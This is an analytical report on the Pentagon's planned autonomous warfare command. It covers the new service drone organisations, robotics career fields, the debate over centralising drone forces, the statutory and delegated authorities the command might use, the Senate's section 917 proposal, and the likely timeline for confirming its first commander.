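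The aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts deployed on 8 October with an unmanned surface vessel, which Cao called a first for a carrier strike group and "a force multiplier" (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). He also cited a robot boat that had rescued the crew of a downed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz, and underwater drones that had cleared mines there. Cao called the carrier group's vessel medium-sized and then large, and the Navy did not identify the model. If it belongs to the medium-sized programme that Hegseth left outside DRPM-UxS, West does not control it.

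The Army had acted before the panel. On 1 October, the day after the Quantico speech, Telle signed a memo ordering the creation of the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). He also told the Army's top weapons buyer to put a single office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reported the news the following day.

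*US Army to redesignate Futures Command as FASCOM* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army is converting its Futures and Concepts Command into FASCOM, which will become responsible for integrating autonomous systems across everything the Army does in combat. The existing headquarters was only eight months old. *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (Borgeson, 2026) records its activation in February under Michael McCurry, a lieutenant general, which is a three-star rank. FASCOM's head will also have three stars, so the Army can create the new command without adding a general at a time when Hegseth is abolishing such posts.

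*Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) identifies FASCOM as the Army's component under AutoWarCom. FASCOM is a futures headquarters, which works out how the Army should fight and what equipment it will need, and it does not contain the Army's combat brigades. If the Army expected the new command mainly to fight, it would more naturally have chosen a headquarters with troops. The Army therefore seems to be preparing for a command that mainly develops and supplies equipment, though it could still assign combat units later.

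One of FASCOM's first tasks is to build autonomous systems for use at corps level (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). A corps controls several divisions and tens of thousands of soldiers, so FASCOM will probably start with larger, longer-range machines and leave the small drones in infantry companies alone for now.

The table lists the main organisations that the Pentagon, the services and Southern Command have created for unmanned systems since April.

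| Month in 2026 | Organisation | Owner | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command | Southern Command | Use unmanned systems in Latin America and the Caribbean |
| June | DRPM-UxS | Office of the defense secretary | Buy most drones for all the services |
| August | Portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems | Department of the Navy | Bring the Navy's and Marine Corps' requirements and buying together |
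| September | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center | Navy | Develop tactics, train sailors, test equipment |
| October | FASCOM | Army | Integrate autonomous systems into the Army |

Cao announced the August office, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). In October he named Christopher Miller to run the Navy's purchases of robotic systems. The consolidation should help Project Agincourt, which can now deal with one or two offices in a service instead of dozens. But it also gives each service a headquarters with its own staff and plans, and a reason to resist handing them over.

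### Creating a job in robotics

Vincent reported that each military department is to have its own framework for the new job categories Hegseth announced at Quantico. The three departments are the Army, the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, and the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The services would therefore apparently keep separate career systems.

A military occupational specialty is a job that a soldier or Marine trains for and earns promotion in. To create one, a service has to write a job description, build a training course, set a promotion path and find positions for the graduates. The Army's new robotics technicians show why each step takes work.

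Major General Jason Slider commands the Army's special operations school, which trains the robotics technicians. He told Breaking Defense that they learn to adapt robotic equipment to the mission, the enemy and the terrain (*Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges*). Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, also reports that the school's chief wants more than drone pilots and mechanics. If a unit's drones lose their video two kilometres out, for example, a pilot notices the loss and a mechanic can replace a broken radio, but the technician has to work out that the enemy is jamming a working radio and find a way round it.

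A job description like this is hard to turn into a course because what students need to know changes every few months, and training on a particular drone soon goes out of date. A school would do better to teach radio, software and electronics, and let students practise on current drones. But such a course takes longer and needs instructors whom drone companies also want to hire.

The number of graduates builds up slowly. In an invented example, the Army wants 1,000 robotics technicians and runs six classes a year with 20 students each, of whom 80% pass, producing 96 new technicians a year. If 10% of those already in the job leave annually, the Army has about 390 after five years. It never reaches 1,000, because at 960 as many technicians leave each year as graduate. Doubling the number of classes gives about 790 after five years. Under either plan, the command would open in October 2027 with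 fewer than 200 graduates and would have to borrow most of its specialists from other jobs.

Robotics specialists are more likely to stay in the military if they have a good chance of promotion. In the early 2010s the Air Force struggled to keep its Predator and Reaper drone pilots, who worked long shifts and were promoted less often than other officers. A sergeant who sees no senior posts in robotics may return to a better-established specialty or leave for a drone maker. To prevent this, the services can reserve some senior posts for robotics specialists and tell promotion boards to value robotics experience.

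The services will fight over the posts. Congress sets the size of each service every year, so unless it allows more people, each new post for a robotics technician must replace an existing one. The Army must also change the staffing documents of every unit that gets a new post. Turning a proposal into a working specialty ordinarily takes a year or more, so the 4 December direction could at most start the process.

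A service could instead teach drone skills in a short course as an extra qualification, so that an infantry soldier stays in the infantry. This is faster and spreads the skill widely, but people forget what they don't practise, and a commander who is short of riflemen will use the drone operator as one. It makes sense to train the many people who fly simple drones through short courses and reserve full careers for the few who modify them.

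The Navy is already trying to train robotics specialists while spreading expertise more widely. It has a rating for robotics warfare specialists, which Admiral Daryl Caudle, its top officer, wants to strengthen. But he also wrote that "robotic and autonomous warfare cannot remain the expertise of a small community" (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). He was introducing the Navy's new centre in September, six days before Hegseth announced the command, so he wasn't commenting on Hegseth's plan, but his statement expresses the main worry about it well.

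### The argument over central control

Supporters of a single command point first to duplicated work. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that the Army found two of its program executive offices, which are large buying organisations, managing ground robots and another two managing unmanned aircraft. Separate offices can each pay for the same test and choose radios that don't work together. Caudle described a similar problem at sea, where the air, surface and underwater communities had advanced their experiments separately for years.

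These examples support consolidation, but they are weaker evidence for a combatant command. The waste was inside the Army and inside the Navy, and both are now dealing with it themselves. DRPM-UxS already has the power to tackle duplication between services, such as the Army and the Marine Corps each developing a similar quadcopter.

A better argument for the command is that drones need a senior advocate in budget disputes. Most senior officers made their careers in ships, crewed aircraft or conventional ground units, and they must choose between those and drones when money is short. In *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*, Seck (2026) reports that a Defense Innovation Unit leader complained in September that the Navy needed to "start killing manned programs". A four-star officer whose whole job is unmanned warfare would argue for drones in every such dispute.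 Congress created Special Operations Command in 1987 for much the same reason, after the services had neglected their commandos for years and an attempt to rescue hostages in Iran had ended in disaster.

Critics can reply that commandos are a small and separate force, while drones are becoming ordinary equipment like radios or machine guns, and few would propose a separate command for those. An infantry company under fire needs its own drone within minutes. If the drone belongs to another organisation, the company has to ask for it, and the people who send it haven't trained with the soldiers on the ground.

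Britain tried this with machine guns. In 1915 it moved the heavy ones from its infantry battalions to a new Machine Gun Corps, which trained the crews and developed tactics. It disbanded the corps in 1922 and returned the guns to the infantry. A separate organisation may be the quickest way to learn how to use a new weapon, but a poor place to keep it permanently.

The force-structure objection is more immediate. Force structure means the number and kinds of units a military has, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) lists it with money as a possible obstacle. A new headquarters needs people who already know drones, and most of them are in the units that use drones now. If an infantry battalion has 30 good operators and the command takes ten, the battalion loses a third of them and may wait years for replacements. The command would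 also need staff. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 1,000 people at the headquarters and 200 in each of five component commands would fill 2,000 posts, more than three battalions of 600.

Supporters can explain where much of the office staff would come from. Converting an existing headquarters, as the Army is doing with FASCOM, creates fewer new posts than building one from nothing, and DRPM-UxS already employs some of the buyers the command would need. Experienced operators are harder to find, because converting a headquarters doesn't produce them.

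Ukraine, Hegseth's main example, set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, while its ordinary brigades kept their own drone units. The Pentagon could copy this by leaving small drones with the units that use them and making the command responsible for training standards, experiments and perhaps a few specialised long-range units. To protect the ordinary units, the guidance could limit how many operators the command may take from any one of them until the schools train enough new ones. West and Strasiser could write such a limit without waiting for Congress, though Hegseth would probably have to enforce it.

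### The battalion that lost its drone mission

A military service can reassign a drone unit when nobody outside the service has a claim on its soldiers, as the Army did when it sent a drone battalion in Europe back to infantry work. In November 2025 the Army assigned the 600-soldier battalion, part of the 173rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, to operate as a dedicated drone force called the Unmanned Assault Battalion. The battalion studied Ukrainian tactics and tested equipment. Less than a year later the Army decided to end the mission after an exercise in Germany in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026).

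Senators Jeanne Shaheen, Thom Tillis and Angus King and Representative Mike Turner objected in a letter of 1 September that the Army was closing a unit in Europe "without announcing a new home for this specialized drone capability". They argued that the unit was "ideally placed" to learn from Ukrainian troops and requested a briefing by 21 September. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would answer the lawmakers directly.

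The Army had a reasonable case for ending the battalion's work, since an Army official described it as part of an experiment, and a brigade that may have to parachute into a crisis needs its infantry. The official said the experiment had produced a draft concept for how such a unit could support a brigade and would hand over its findings after the exercise. But a written report preserves only part of what 600 people learn in a year. By mid-October the Army was creating new formations to test autonomous warfare, according to Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026). Unless the Army moves some of the battalion's soldiers into these units, they will have to relearn a good deal of what the battalion learned.

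If AutoWarCom had existed, its influence would have depended on whether Hegseth had assigned the battalion to it. If he had, AutoWarCom's commander could have objected to losing the battalion and taken the dispute to him. Otherwise, the commander could only have asked the Army to reconsider or offered to pay for another year.

It is also unclear whose priorities the decision reflected. The lawmakers linked it to the "back to basics" approach of General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, but also asked whether the order came from the Army or from the Pentagon's leadership. LaNeve, a former military assistant to Hegseth, succeeded General Randy George, whom Hegseth ousted in April. George had pushed hard for drones, as had Dan Driscoll, the departing Army secretary, who resigned after months of clashes with Hegseth. If the order did come from Hegseth's office, a new command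 that answers to him could not have saved the battalion.

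## Obtaining legal powers from Congress or by delegation

Project Agincourt has until 31 December to confer with Congress about the acquisition and service-like authorities it wants for the command. That leaves very little time to pass a law, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills expire then. In practice, the next Congress would have to act on any request the Pentagon first makes in the last week of December.

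How much this matters depends on which steps need a law. The president can create the headquarters with a signature, but some of the powers Hegseth wants for the organisation he described at Quantico belong to the military services by law. Vincent wrote in her article on the memo that a new unified combatant command "requires statutory authorization and other major reforms", which is wrong about the headquarters but closer to the truth about the organisation Hegseth described.

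### Creating the headquarters

Title 10 of the United States Code contains most federal law on the armed forces, and its chapter 6 covers combatant commands. Under section 161, printed in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president "shall" establish combatant commands "to perform military missions" and decide on their force structure. He acts through the defense secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress doesn't vote on a new command, but the president must notify and brief it within 60 days. If Trump created the command on 1 October 2027, the notice would be due by 30 November. This duty doesn't apply during hostilities, so the war with Iran might excuse him from it.

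Trump has used this power before. In August 2018 Congress ordered the creation of a space command under Strategic Command. That December Trump established Space Command as a full combatant command in a short memo citing section 161. A year later Congress repealed its requirement for the subordinate command. Hegseth's plan for drones changed in the same way between April and September, from a subordinate command to a full one.

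A president can also close a command. In January 2011 Barack Obama approved closing Joint Forces Command in a memo of similar length, on the recommendation of his defense secretary and the chairman. Of the eleven combatant commands, only Special Operations Command and Cyber Command have their own sections in chapter 6.

Section 161 requires a unified combatant command to have "broad, continuing missions" and forces from at least two military departments. A headquarters that only bought drones and wrote standards would not easily fit that definition, and the Army's designated component, FASCOM, has no combat brigades to contribute. Hegseth would probably have to assign the command some units, perhaps an Army drone battalion and a squadron of Navy robot boats. Section 162 requires the services to assign the forces he specifies, as long as the result fits the force structure the president has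 set. Any unit he doesn't assign stays with its service.

The clearest public sign that the command legally exists would be a presidential memo like the one from 2018. A speech, a logo or staff working in borrowed offices would not be enough to show that it does.

### What commanders can do under existing law

Section 164 lets every combatant commander organise assigned forces, train them together, and direct their operations and logistics. The commander also approves whatever parts of their administration and support the mission requires, and must tell the secretary if this authority isn't enough to command them effectively. These powers concern forces the commander already has, and don't include buying a new type of drone or changing how the Navy promotes its sailors.

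Special Operations Command has much more legal authority. Section 167, also on govinfo, makes its commander responsible for developing doctrine, preparing budget proposals, controlling spending on special operations forces and approving requirements. The commander can also develop and buy "special operations-peculiar equipment", and has the contracting powers of "the head of an agency" to do so. In procurement law, the head of an agency is the top official of a buying organisation, who gives its contracting officers their power to sign contracts.

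Special Operations Command has only limited power over careers. Its commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the services on assignments, retention and special pay, but the services still decide who gets promoted. If Hegseth wants the new commander to do more than advise on robotics careers, that commander will need powers that even Special Operations Command lacks.

Congress needed three laws to get that far. The first, in 1986, required the command and listed its functions, but evidently left the commander too dependent on people who had not wanted the command. In December 1987 Congress added the agency-head powers and ordered the secretary to give the commander "sufficient resources". In 1988 it added control over spending.

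Special Operations Command's buying power under section 167 depends on the word "peculiar." The Army buys the standard Black Hawk helicopter, for example, and Special Operations Command pays for the extra equipment its crews need for night raids. That line is harder to draw for drones, because a quadcopter that every infantry platoon carries isn't peculiar to any one force. A narrow definition, such as long-range attack drones and swarming software, would leave most small drones with the services, but a wide one would let the new command buy almost anything without a crew, which the services would fight.

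Copying section 167 would not necessarily make buying faster either. In *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018), the Congressional Research Service questioned the perception that Special Operations Command has unique powers that make it faster and more efficient. Section 167 puts the command's acquisition chief under "the same oversight as the service acquisition executives". Much of the command's speed probably comes from small orders and from buyers who work close to the users. Project Agincourt can try to copy both practices without a new law.

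Cyber Command got its powers more gradually. It spent eight years under Strategic Command before becoming a full combatant command in 2018. Congress passed section 167b in 2016, giving its commander a similar list of duties for doctrine, budgets, requirements and training. Congress granted contracting authority separately and at first limited it to $75 million a year. It also required both commands to have an inspector general who audits their purchasing (the Cyber Command requirement is on govinfo).

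### The Senate committee's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a drone command more than three months before Hegseth's speech. It included the command in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy, and approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

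The bill would allow, but not require, the president to create the command. Section 917, as printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), states that the president "may establish" a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). The Senate Armed Services Committee also summarised the provision as "permitting the establishment" of one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* overstates the provision by describing it as a proposal to "mandate" the command. The choice of "may" looks deliberate, because the six sections just before it use "shall" to require the president to maintain the regional commands.

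Since the president can already create commands under section 161, the permission adds little. The rest of section 917 matters more, because it describes the organisation that the committee had in mind:

- **Mission.** The commander would handle the functions the secretary assigns, including force generation (producing trained and equipped units), joint training, doctrine and use of the systems "through other combatant commands".
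- **Control of forces.** The commander could not control operations in another command's area unless that area's commander agreed or the secretary specifically ordered it.
- **Contracting.** The secretary "may delegate" power to buy limited quantities for experiments, prototypes and first fielding, with a ceiling of $20 million per contract. The commander could also buy equipment that a military department has already put in a priced catalogue, without that ceiling.
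- **Careers.** The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each set up a component command with its own robotics specialties, promotion tracks and training.
- **Testing.** The commander would be the main authority for deciding whether robotic systems work in realistic conditions.

The bill would also give the command a separate category in the defence budget.

Much of this matches Hegseth's plan, and the career provisions resemble the direction to the services that was due on 4 December. The committee was clearer than AutoWarCom's mission statement about who fights. The command it proposed would produce forces and pass them to regional commanders. Unlike the mission statement, section 917 also covers defence against enemy drones.

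The contracting limits fit less well with Hegseth's aim to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". If the 12 companies in the first round of the Drone Dominance Program had split its 30,000 drones equally at $5,000 each, every contract would have been worth $12.5 million, and the command could have signed them all under its $20 million ceiling. In the planned last round, five companies equally splitting 150,000 drones at $2,300 apiece would get about $69 million each, well over the ceiling.

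The catalogue route might solve this, since it has no ceiling, but it works only if a military department has listed the drone. Hegseth has put the Pentagon's drone marketplaces under DRPM-UxS, which is not a military department. If a service refused to list a product, the command could probably not buy it this way in bulk. West's team could fix this drafting problem in a single meeting with committee staff, if they meet before the text is finished.

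DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) quotes committee staff on their reasons. One said that Replicator had bought equipment without a coherent way to turn it into units and deliver them to combatant commanders. The staff also differed from Hegseth's plan in expecting the command to hand force generation back to the services "sometime in the future". That would answer part of the objection that drones are becoming ordinary equipment, but section 917 sets no date or mechanism for the handover. The component commands and promotion tracks that services have to build for RASCOM would be hard to dismantle later.

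The proposal would also require 11 subordinate headquarters under RASCOM: one for each of the six regional commands, one for joint standards and requirements, and four service components. Some could be converted from existing staffs, such as Southern Command's drone organisation, but having this many headquarters fits poorly with a 20% cut in generals and admirals.

The testing provision also warrants scrutiny because one commander would help to write the requirement, buy the first batch and judge whether it works. The Pentagon's independent testing director would keep oversight of the programmes on his list, but these are mostly large, and cheap drones can easily fall outside it. Section 917 also leaves out the contracting inspector general that Congress required for the special operations and cyber commands.

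The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), which lobbies for the Air Force, opposed the whole section. Its leaders told the committee in AFA's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that unmanned aircraft, submarines and armoured vehicles should be developed alongside the crewed ones they will operate with. They quoted David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warned that a separate command would add "a new seam in command and control".

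The argument for designing drones together with crewed systems is strong for the jet-powered drones meant to accompany fighters, but Hegseth has left those outside West's portfolio. It is weak for a $2,300 quadcopter, which has no crewed counterpart. On the seam between RASCOM and the regional commands, the letter gives too little weight to the limits in section 917, which leave a regional commander in control of operations in the region. But RASCOM would pay for the drone headquarters that the regional commander directs, so the two could still disagree over what to buy and whom to train.

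### Where the defence bill stands

The proposal has made little progress since June. According to Federal Budget IQ, the House Armed Services Committee's bill has no matching language. Federal Budget IQ expected negotiators from the two chambers to settle the matter. The House narrowly passed its bill in July. On 14 July the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version, voting 50–46 in favour when it needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

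Cassidy and Swick (2026) wrote on 28 October, in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, that Senate Democrats had blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran and that the Senate had not advanced it since. The protest was unrelated to drones, and by early December there was no sign that the bill had moved.

Congress could still enact an NDAA this year even though the Senate bill has stalled. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, usually in December, and in several recent years committee leaders negotiated a final text even though the Senate had not passed its own version. Section 917 could survive such a negotiation, or the House could insist on dropping it. The leaders could also change the section, including the command's name, to suit the Pentagon's new plan.

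If the provision is left out of this year's NDAA, the next regular chance is the NDAA for fiscal 2028. On the usual timetable, Congress would finish it in December 2027, about two months after the command is supposed to be working. A separate bill could move faster, though few do.

The practical deadline for conferring is the day negotiators close the text, which may well come before 31 December. West and Strasiser could meet the memo's deadline with a briefing on 30 December and still be too late to affect the bill. They would do better to send the committees exact wording for each power they want and explain why existing law doesn't cover it. The armed services committees are the obvious place to start, but the appropriations committees control the money. Briefing only the majority's staff would not be enough, because senators from either party can hold up a bill.

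Outsiders may not learn whether the talks took place. Good evidence that they did would be a legislative proposal from the Pentagon, a committee member confirming a briefing, or a final NDAA that uses the name Autonomous Warfare Command. If a law instead permits a command called RASCOM and Trump uses section 161 to create one called AutoWarCom, the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the conditions attached to RASCOM don't apply, though the committees would presumably notice.

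### Delegation as the fallback

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers that he holds. Under section 113 of Title 10, he can exercise those powers through any person or organisation in the department that he designates, unless a law specifically prohibits it.

The defense secretary also can't simply move the services' legal duties to somebody else. Title 10 makes the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force responsible for recruiting, training and equipping their forces, and section 125 forbids him to substantially transfer a function that a law assigns to a particular official. The president can override that ban during hostilities, but the transfer then lasts only until he decides that the hostilities are over. The war with Iran could in theory allow such a transfer, but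 a temporary arrangement would be a strange basis for a permanent headquarters.

Hegseth can, however, direct the services closely while leaving the duties with them, because the service secretaries work under his authority. His June memo on DRPM-UxS took this approach.

Contracting is probably the easiest power to delegate. The defense secretary is an agency head for contracting purposes, and several Pentagon organisations outside the services buy with power he has delegated. Transportation Command is a good precedent for the fallback because it runs its own contracting office, which hires commercial ships and aircraft, even though chapter 6 has no section about that command.

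Joint Forces Command is a less encouraging precedent. Congress passed a section on delegating limited acquisition authority to that command in 2003 and repealed it in 2018, according to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 167a*. The section could mean that the secretary needed permission to delegate such a power to a combatant commander, or that Congress only wanted to limit how he used a power to delegate that he already had. The second reading fits better with Transportation Command, but a losing bidder's lawyers would have reason to argue for the first.

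The table applies these rules to the six kinds of power the command might want. The table is an interpretation of the statutes, since the Pentagon has not published its own list.

| Power | What Hegseth can do now | What needs a law | What a later secretary could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Delegate his own power to sign contracts | A power that belongs to the commander directly, as in section 167 | The whole delegation, though signed contracts would remain binding |
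| Budget control | Let the commander draft drone budgets and guide the services' spending | New money, and transfers above the limits Congress sets | The commander's role, but not the purposes Congress attached to the money |
| Requirements | Give the commander the final say on what drones must do | Nothing, except to make the role permanent | All of it |
| Training | Set common standards and order joint courses | Taking over the services' legal duty to train | The standards and the courses |
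| Personnel | Order new specialties and let the commander advise on promotions | Separate promotion boards, recruiting or a larger force | The orders, though people already trained would remain |
| Command of forces | Assign units once the president has created the command | Nothing | The assignment of units; closing the command takes the president |

Hegseth can carry out much of the plan without Congress. He could give the commander assigned units, a contracting office and the final say over requirements, which is more than most combatant commanders have. The largest gaps in what he can do alone are in money and careers, where a reluctant service can do the most to weaken a new organisation.

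The simplest version of the fallback would leave DRPM-UxS as the legal buyer and make its head the command's acquisition chief as well. The commander would decide what the forces need, and the acquisition chief would buy it using existing powers. Contracting officers would not have to move in the middle of a purchase. But the acquisition chief would answer to both the commander and the secretary, so the arrangement would work only while the two wanted roughly the same drones.

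Delegation could give the command more freedom than the Senate's bill would. Without section 917, chapter 6 would not limit the commander's contracts to $20 million. If Congress enacts the section, Hegseth could still claim a separate, unlimited power to delegate, but he would have to argue that a specific legal limit has no effect. Rather than rely on that argument, West should probably ask the committees to raise the ceiling or apply it only to prototypes.

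Delegation can't make the command's powers permanent. The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, less than 16 months after the target date for the command, and a new secretary could cancel Hegseth's delegations that week. A service that dislikes losing control over its drones would therefore have a good reason to cooperate slowly and wait. The committee's bill postpones two other reorganisations of the Pentagon's leadership until 20 January 2029, but it does not delay the drone command.

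A law would protect the command's powers better than delegation alone, depending on its wording. Section 167 gives contracting power directly to the special operations commander, and a secretary can't take it back. Section 917 of the bill only allows the secretary to delegate that power, so he could withdraw it even if Congress passed the bill. The president could also close RASCOM, because the bill doesn't require him to have such a command. If Hegseth wants the command to outlast him, he needs to persuade Congress to require it by writing "shall" into the bill.

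### Speed and congressional oversight

The Pentagon argues for using its existing powers because technology changes faster than Congress legislates. In a January 2026 speech published by the Department of War, Hegseth said that innovation was moving "at a pace we can't even foresee" and blamed a "risk averse culture" for keeping good equipment from the troops. A delegation can take effect on the day he signs it, while a request for a new law could take a year and end up in a bill that fails because of a dispute over an unrelated war.

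This argument is persuasive for buying small drones, because a bad purchase costs little and the enemy's jamming may change every few weeks, so a delay of months can make the equipment useless. It is much less persuasive for the structure of a four-star headquarters, where questions such as who controls robotics careers do not change that quickly.

Lawmakers have also heard requests for flexibility before. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) suggests that they are broadly friendly to innovation but worried that the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it received in the last few years. Committee staff will probably ask West which of his existing powers he has tried and where they fell short. He will have trouble answering until DRPM-UxS finishes its list of inherited programmes.

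Field also sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and the Senate's version relies heavily on funding restrictions. One section, for instance, would withhold funds until Congress receives information about the makers of small drones. The committee evidently doubts that the Pentagon will answer questions voluntarily.

Cassidy and Swick go further, arguing that the administration has expanded executive power most aggressively at the Defense Department, that Congress has largely let it, and that the next Congress should take back its role in defence policy. Before the November elections, they expected Democrats to win at least one chamber. They also point out that passing a law may not be enough, because the administration has disputed or ignored some of the limits in last year's NDAA. They think Congress has to enforce such limits through investigations,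 its power over spending and, in the extreme case, impeachment.

They were writing about the department as a whole, and the command is a fairly mild example. Trump would be using a power that Congress gave presidents in 1986, and the Senate committee proposed much the same headquarters before Hegseth did. The memo's fallback is closer to what worries them. A secretary who asks Congress for powers, fails to get them and then assembles something similar from delegations may be acting within the law, but lawmakers would have good reason to feel bypassed if they had deliberately refused the request. They would have less reason if they had just not voted on it.

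Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviewed Hegseth's recent initiatives on 20 October in *Reshaping Defense*. Some have bipartisan support and others face opposition, but "all face a long process" (Cancian, 2026). The Senate committee's proposal is evidence of support for the drone command, but the House committee's silence shows that the idea is still far from approval. Delegation would shorten the process for Hegseth but not for his successors, who would each have to decide whether to renew what he had signed.

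Delegation would also require fewer reports to Congress. Section 917 would require the Pentagon to report on the command's staffing, spending and career paths within 180 days of the law's enactment, then every year for five more fiscal years. Under a delegation, Congress would get the notice and briefing that section 161 requires, unless the hostilities exception applied, and would have to request any other information.

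Congress could raise the $20 million ceiling and give the commander contracting power directly. In return, it could require a contracting inspector general, a public list of the larger contracts, and independent testing before any order above a set size. West would get powers that the next secretary couldn't cancel, and the committees would find out early if the fast purchases were going wrong.

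## Choosing and confirming the first commander

The Pentagon has until Thursday, 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice for the command's first permanent commander. A letter from Hegseth is enough to meet that deadline. The reported milestones include no date for Trump's nomination or the Senate's vote. Based on recent cases, the Senate would probably need six weeks to three months, which fits comfortably before October. In recent administrations, choosing a candidate has caused more delay than Senate confirmation.

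As of 5 December, no established news outlet had named one.

### From recommendation to command

Section 601 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the president decide which military posts carry four stars. He can assign any active-duty officer above colonel, or above captain in the Navy, to such a post, so he could in theory promote a one-star general straight into the job. The officer gets the fourth star only with the Senate's consent. Neither leader of Project Agincourt is eligible, since West is a civilian and Strasiser is enlisted.

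If the candidate would be new to four-star rank, the law requires the head of the candidate's military department to consider all the officers among the best qualified before a name goes to Trump. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then evaluates the candidate's performance in joint posts, which involve working with other services, and Hegseth must send Trump that evaluation with the recommendation. When a four-star post is vacant, Hegseth must also tell the president what qualifications it requires. For this command, that statement would be one of the first documents to describe the commander's job, though the public may never see it.

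Trump can accept the Pentagon's choice, ask for another name or leave the letter unanswered. If he accepts, the White House sends a nomination to the Senate, which posts it on Congress.gov. The posting may not make clear which job the nomination is for. On 29 September, for example, the White House nominated David Miller, a Space Force lieutenant general, for promotion to four-star rank. The next day, the head of the Space Force confirmed on X that Miller was to lead Space Command (Smith, 2026, *LTG David Miller Nominated as Next Leader of U.S. Space Command*).

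The Senate Armed Services Committee then sends the nominee written questions and holds a hearing. This hearing will matter more than most because senators can publicly ask whether the command will mainly fight or equip others, which the Pentagon has so far avoided saying. After the committee votes, the nomination goes to the full Senate, which approves most senior officers without a recorded vote. The officer then receives the fourth star and takes command.

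Trump can nominate the first commander before the command opens. In 2019 the Senate confirmed General John Raymond as the first head of the revived Space Command about two months before its launch, after Trump had signed the memo creating it. Signing a similar memo before the confirmation this time would spare the nominee an argument about whether the post exists.

### How long the Senate takes

On 17 June 2025, Trump nominated Admiral Daryl Caudle to lead the Navy, DefenseScoop reported. The Senate had confirmed him by 1 August, about six weeks later (Ceder, 2025, *Senate confirms new top Navy leader, vice chief for Space Force*).

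Joshua Rudd, an Army lieutenant general, waited about twice as long to lead Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency whose director traditionally also runs the command. Trump nominated him in December 2025, and the Senate confirmed him 71 to 29 on 10 March 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA, Cyber Command get a permanent leader, ending 11-month gap* (2026). He had to appear before both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, while the drone commander should need only one hearing.

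The table applies these times to the new command. The first two rows assume Trump takes two weeks to act on the Pentagon's letter. The last row assumes he takes eight months, as he did to fill the Cyber Command post.

| Case | Nomination | Time in the Senate | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice, quick Senate | 21 January 2027 | Six weeks | 4 March 2027 |
| Quick choice, slow Senate | 21 January 2027 | Three months | 21 April 2027 |
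| Slow choice, quick Senate | 7 September 2027 | Six weeks | 19 October 2027 |

Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and neither officer was the first to hold the job. But even at Rudd's pace, a commander nominated in late June would be in place by 1 October, as long as the Senate's August break did not delay confirmation. The January deadline therefore leaves several months of slack if the commander only has to be in office when the command opens, but much less if the commander is supposed to help design the organisation.

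### What can delay it

The change of Congress is less of a problem than it looks. A nomination lapses if the Senate has not confirmed it when a Congress ends, and the president has to submit it again. That could happen to Miller's nomination, which Smith wrote had 22 session days between 9 November and the end of the current Congress. But the new Congress begins on 3 January, four days before the Pentagon's deadline. If Hegseth uses most of the time he has, Trump's nomination will go straight to the new Senate and can stay there for two years. Rushing to submit it in December would gain very little. However, the new Senate must settle committee assignments before it can hold many hearings, and that sometimes takes weeks.

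Under its rules, the Senate also returns pending nominations when it breaks for more than 30 days, unless every senator agrees to keep them. A nomination still pending in August could be returned this way.

Individual senators can slow a nomination with a hold, a notice that they will object to approving it without a vote. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, placed a hold on Rudd's nomination because he thought Rudd lacked the experience for the job. He was also concerned about Rudd's understanding of the limits on surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). The majority leader, John Thune, got around the hold by winning a procedural vote 68 to 28, and the Senate confirmed Rudd the next day.

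So a hold can't stop a nominee who has majority support, but it forces the leader to spend floor time he wants for other business. The hold probably delayed Rudd's confirmation by a few weeks. He was confirmed 40 days after his Intelligence Committee hearing on 29 January, whereas Douglas Schiess, now the head of the Space Force, was confirmed on 6 August 2026, 21 days after his hearing (Oliverio, 2026, *Senate confirms new chief of space operations*).

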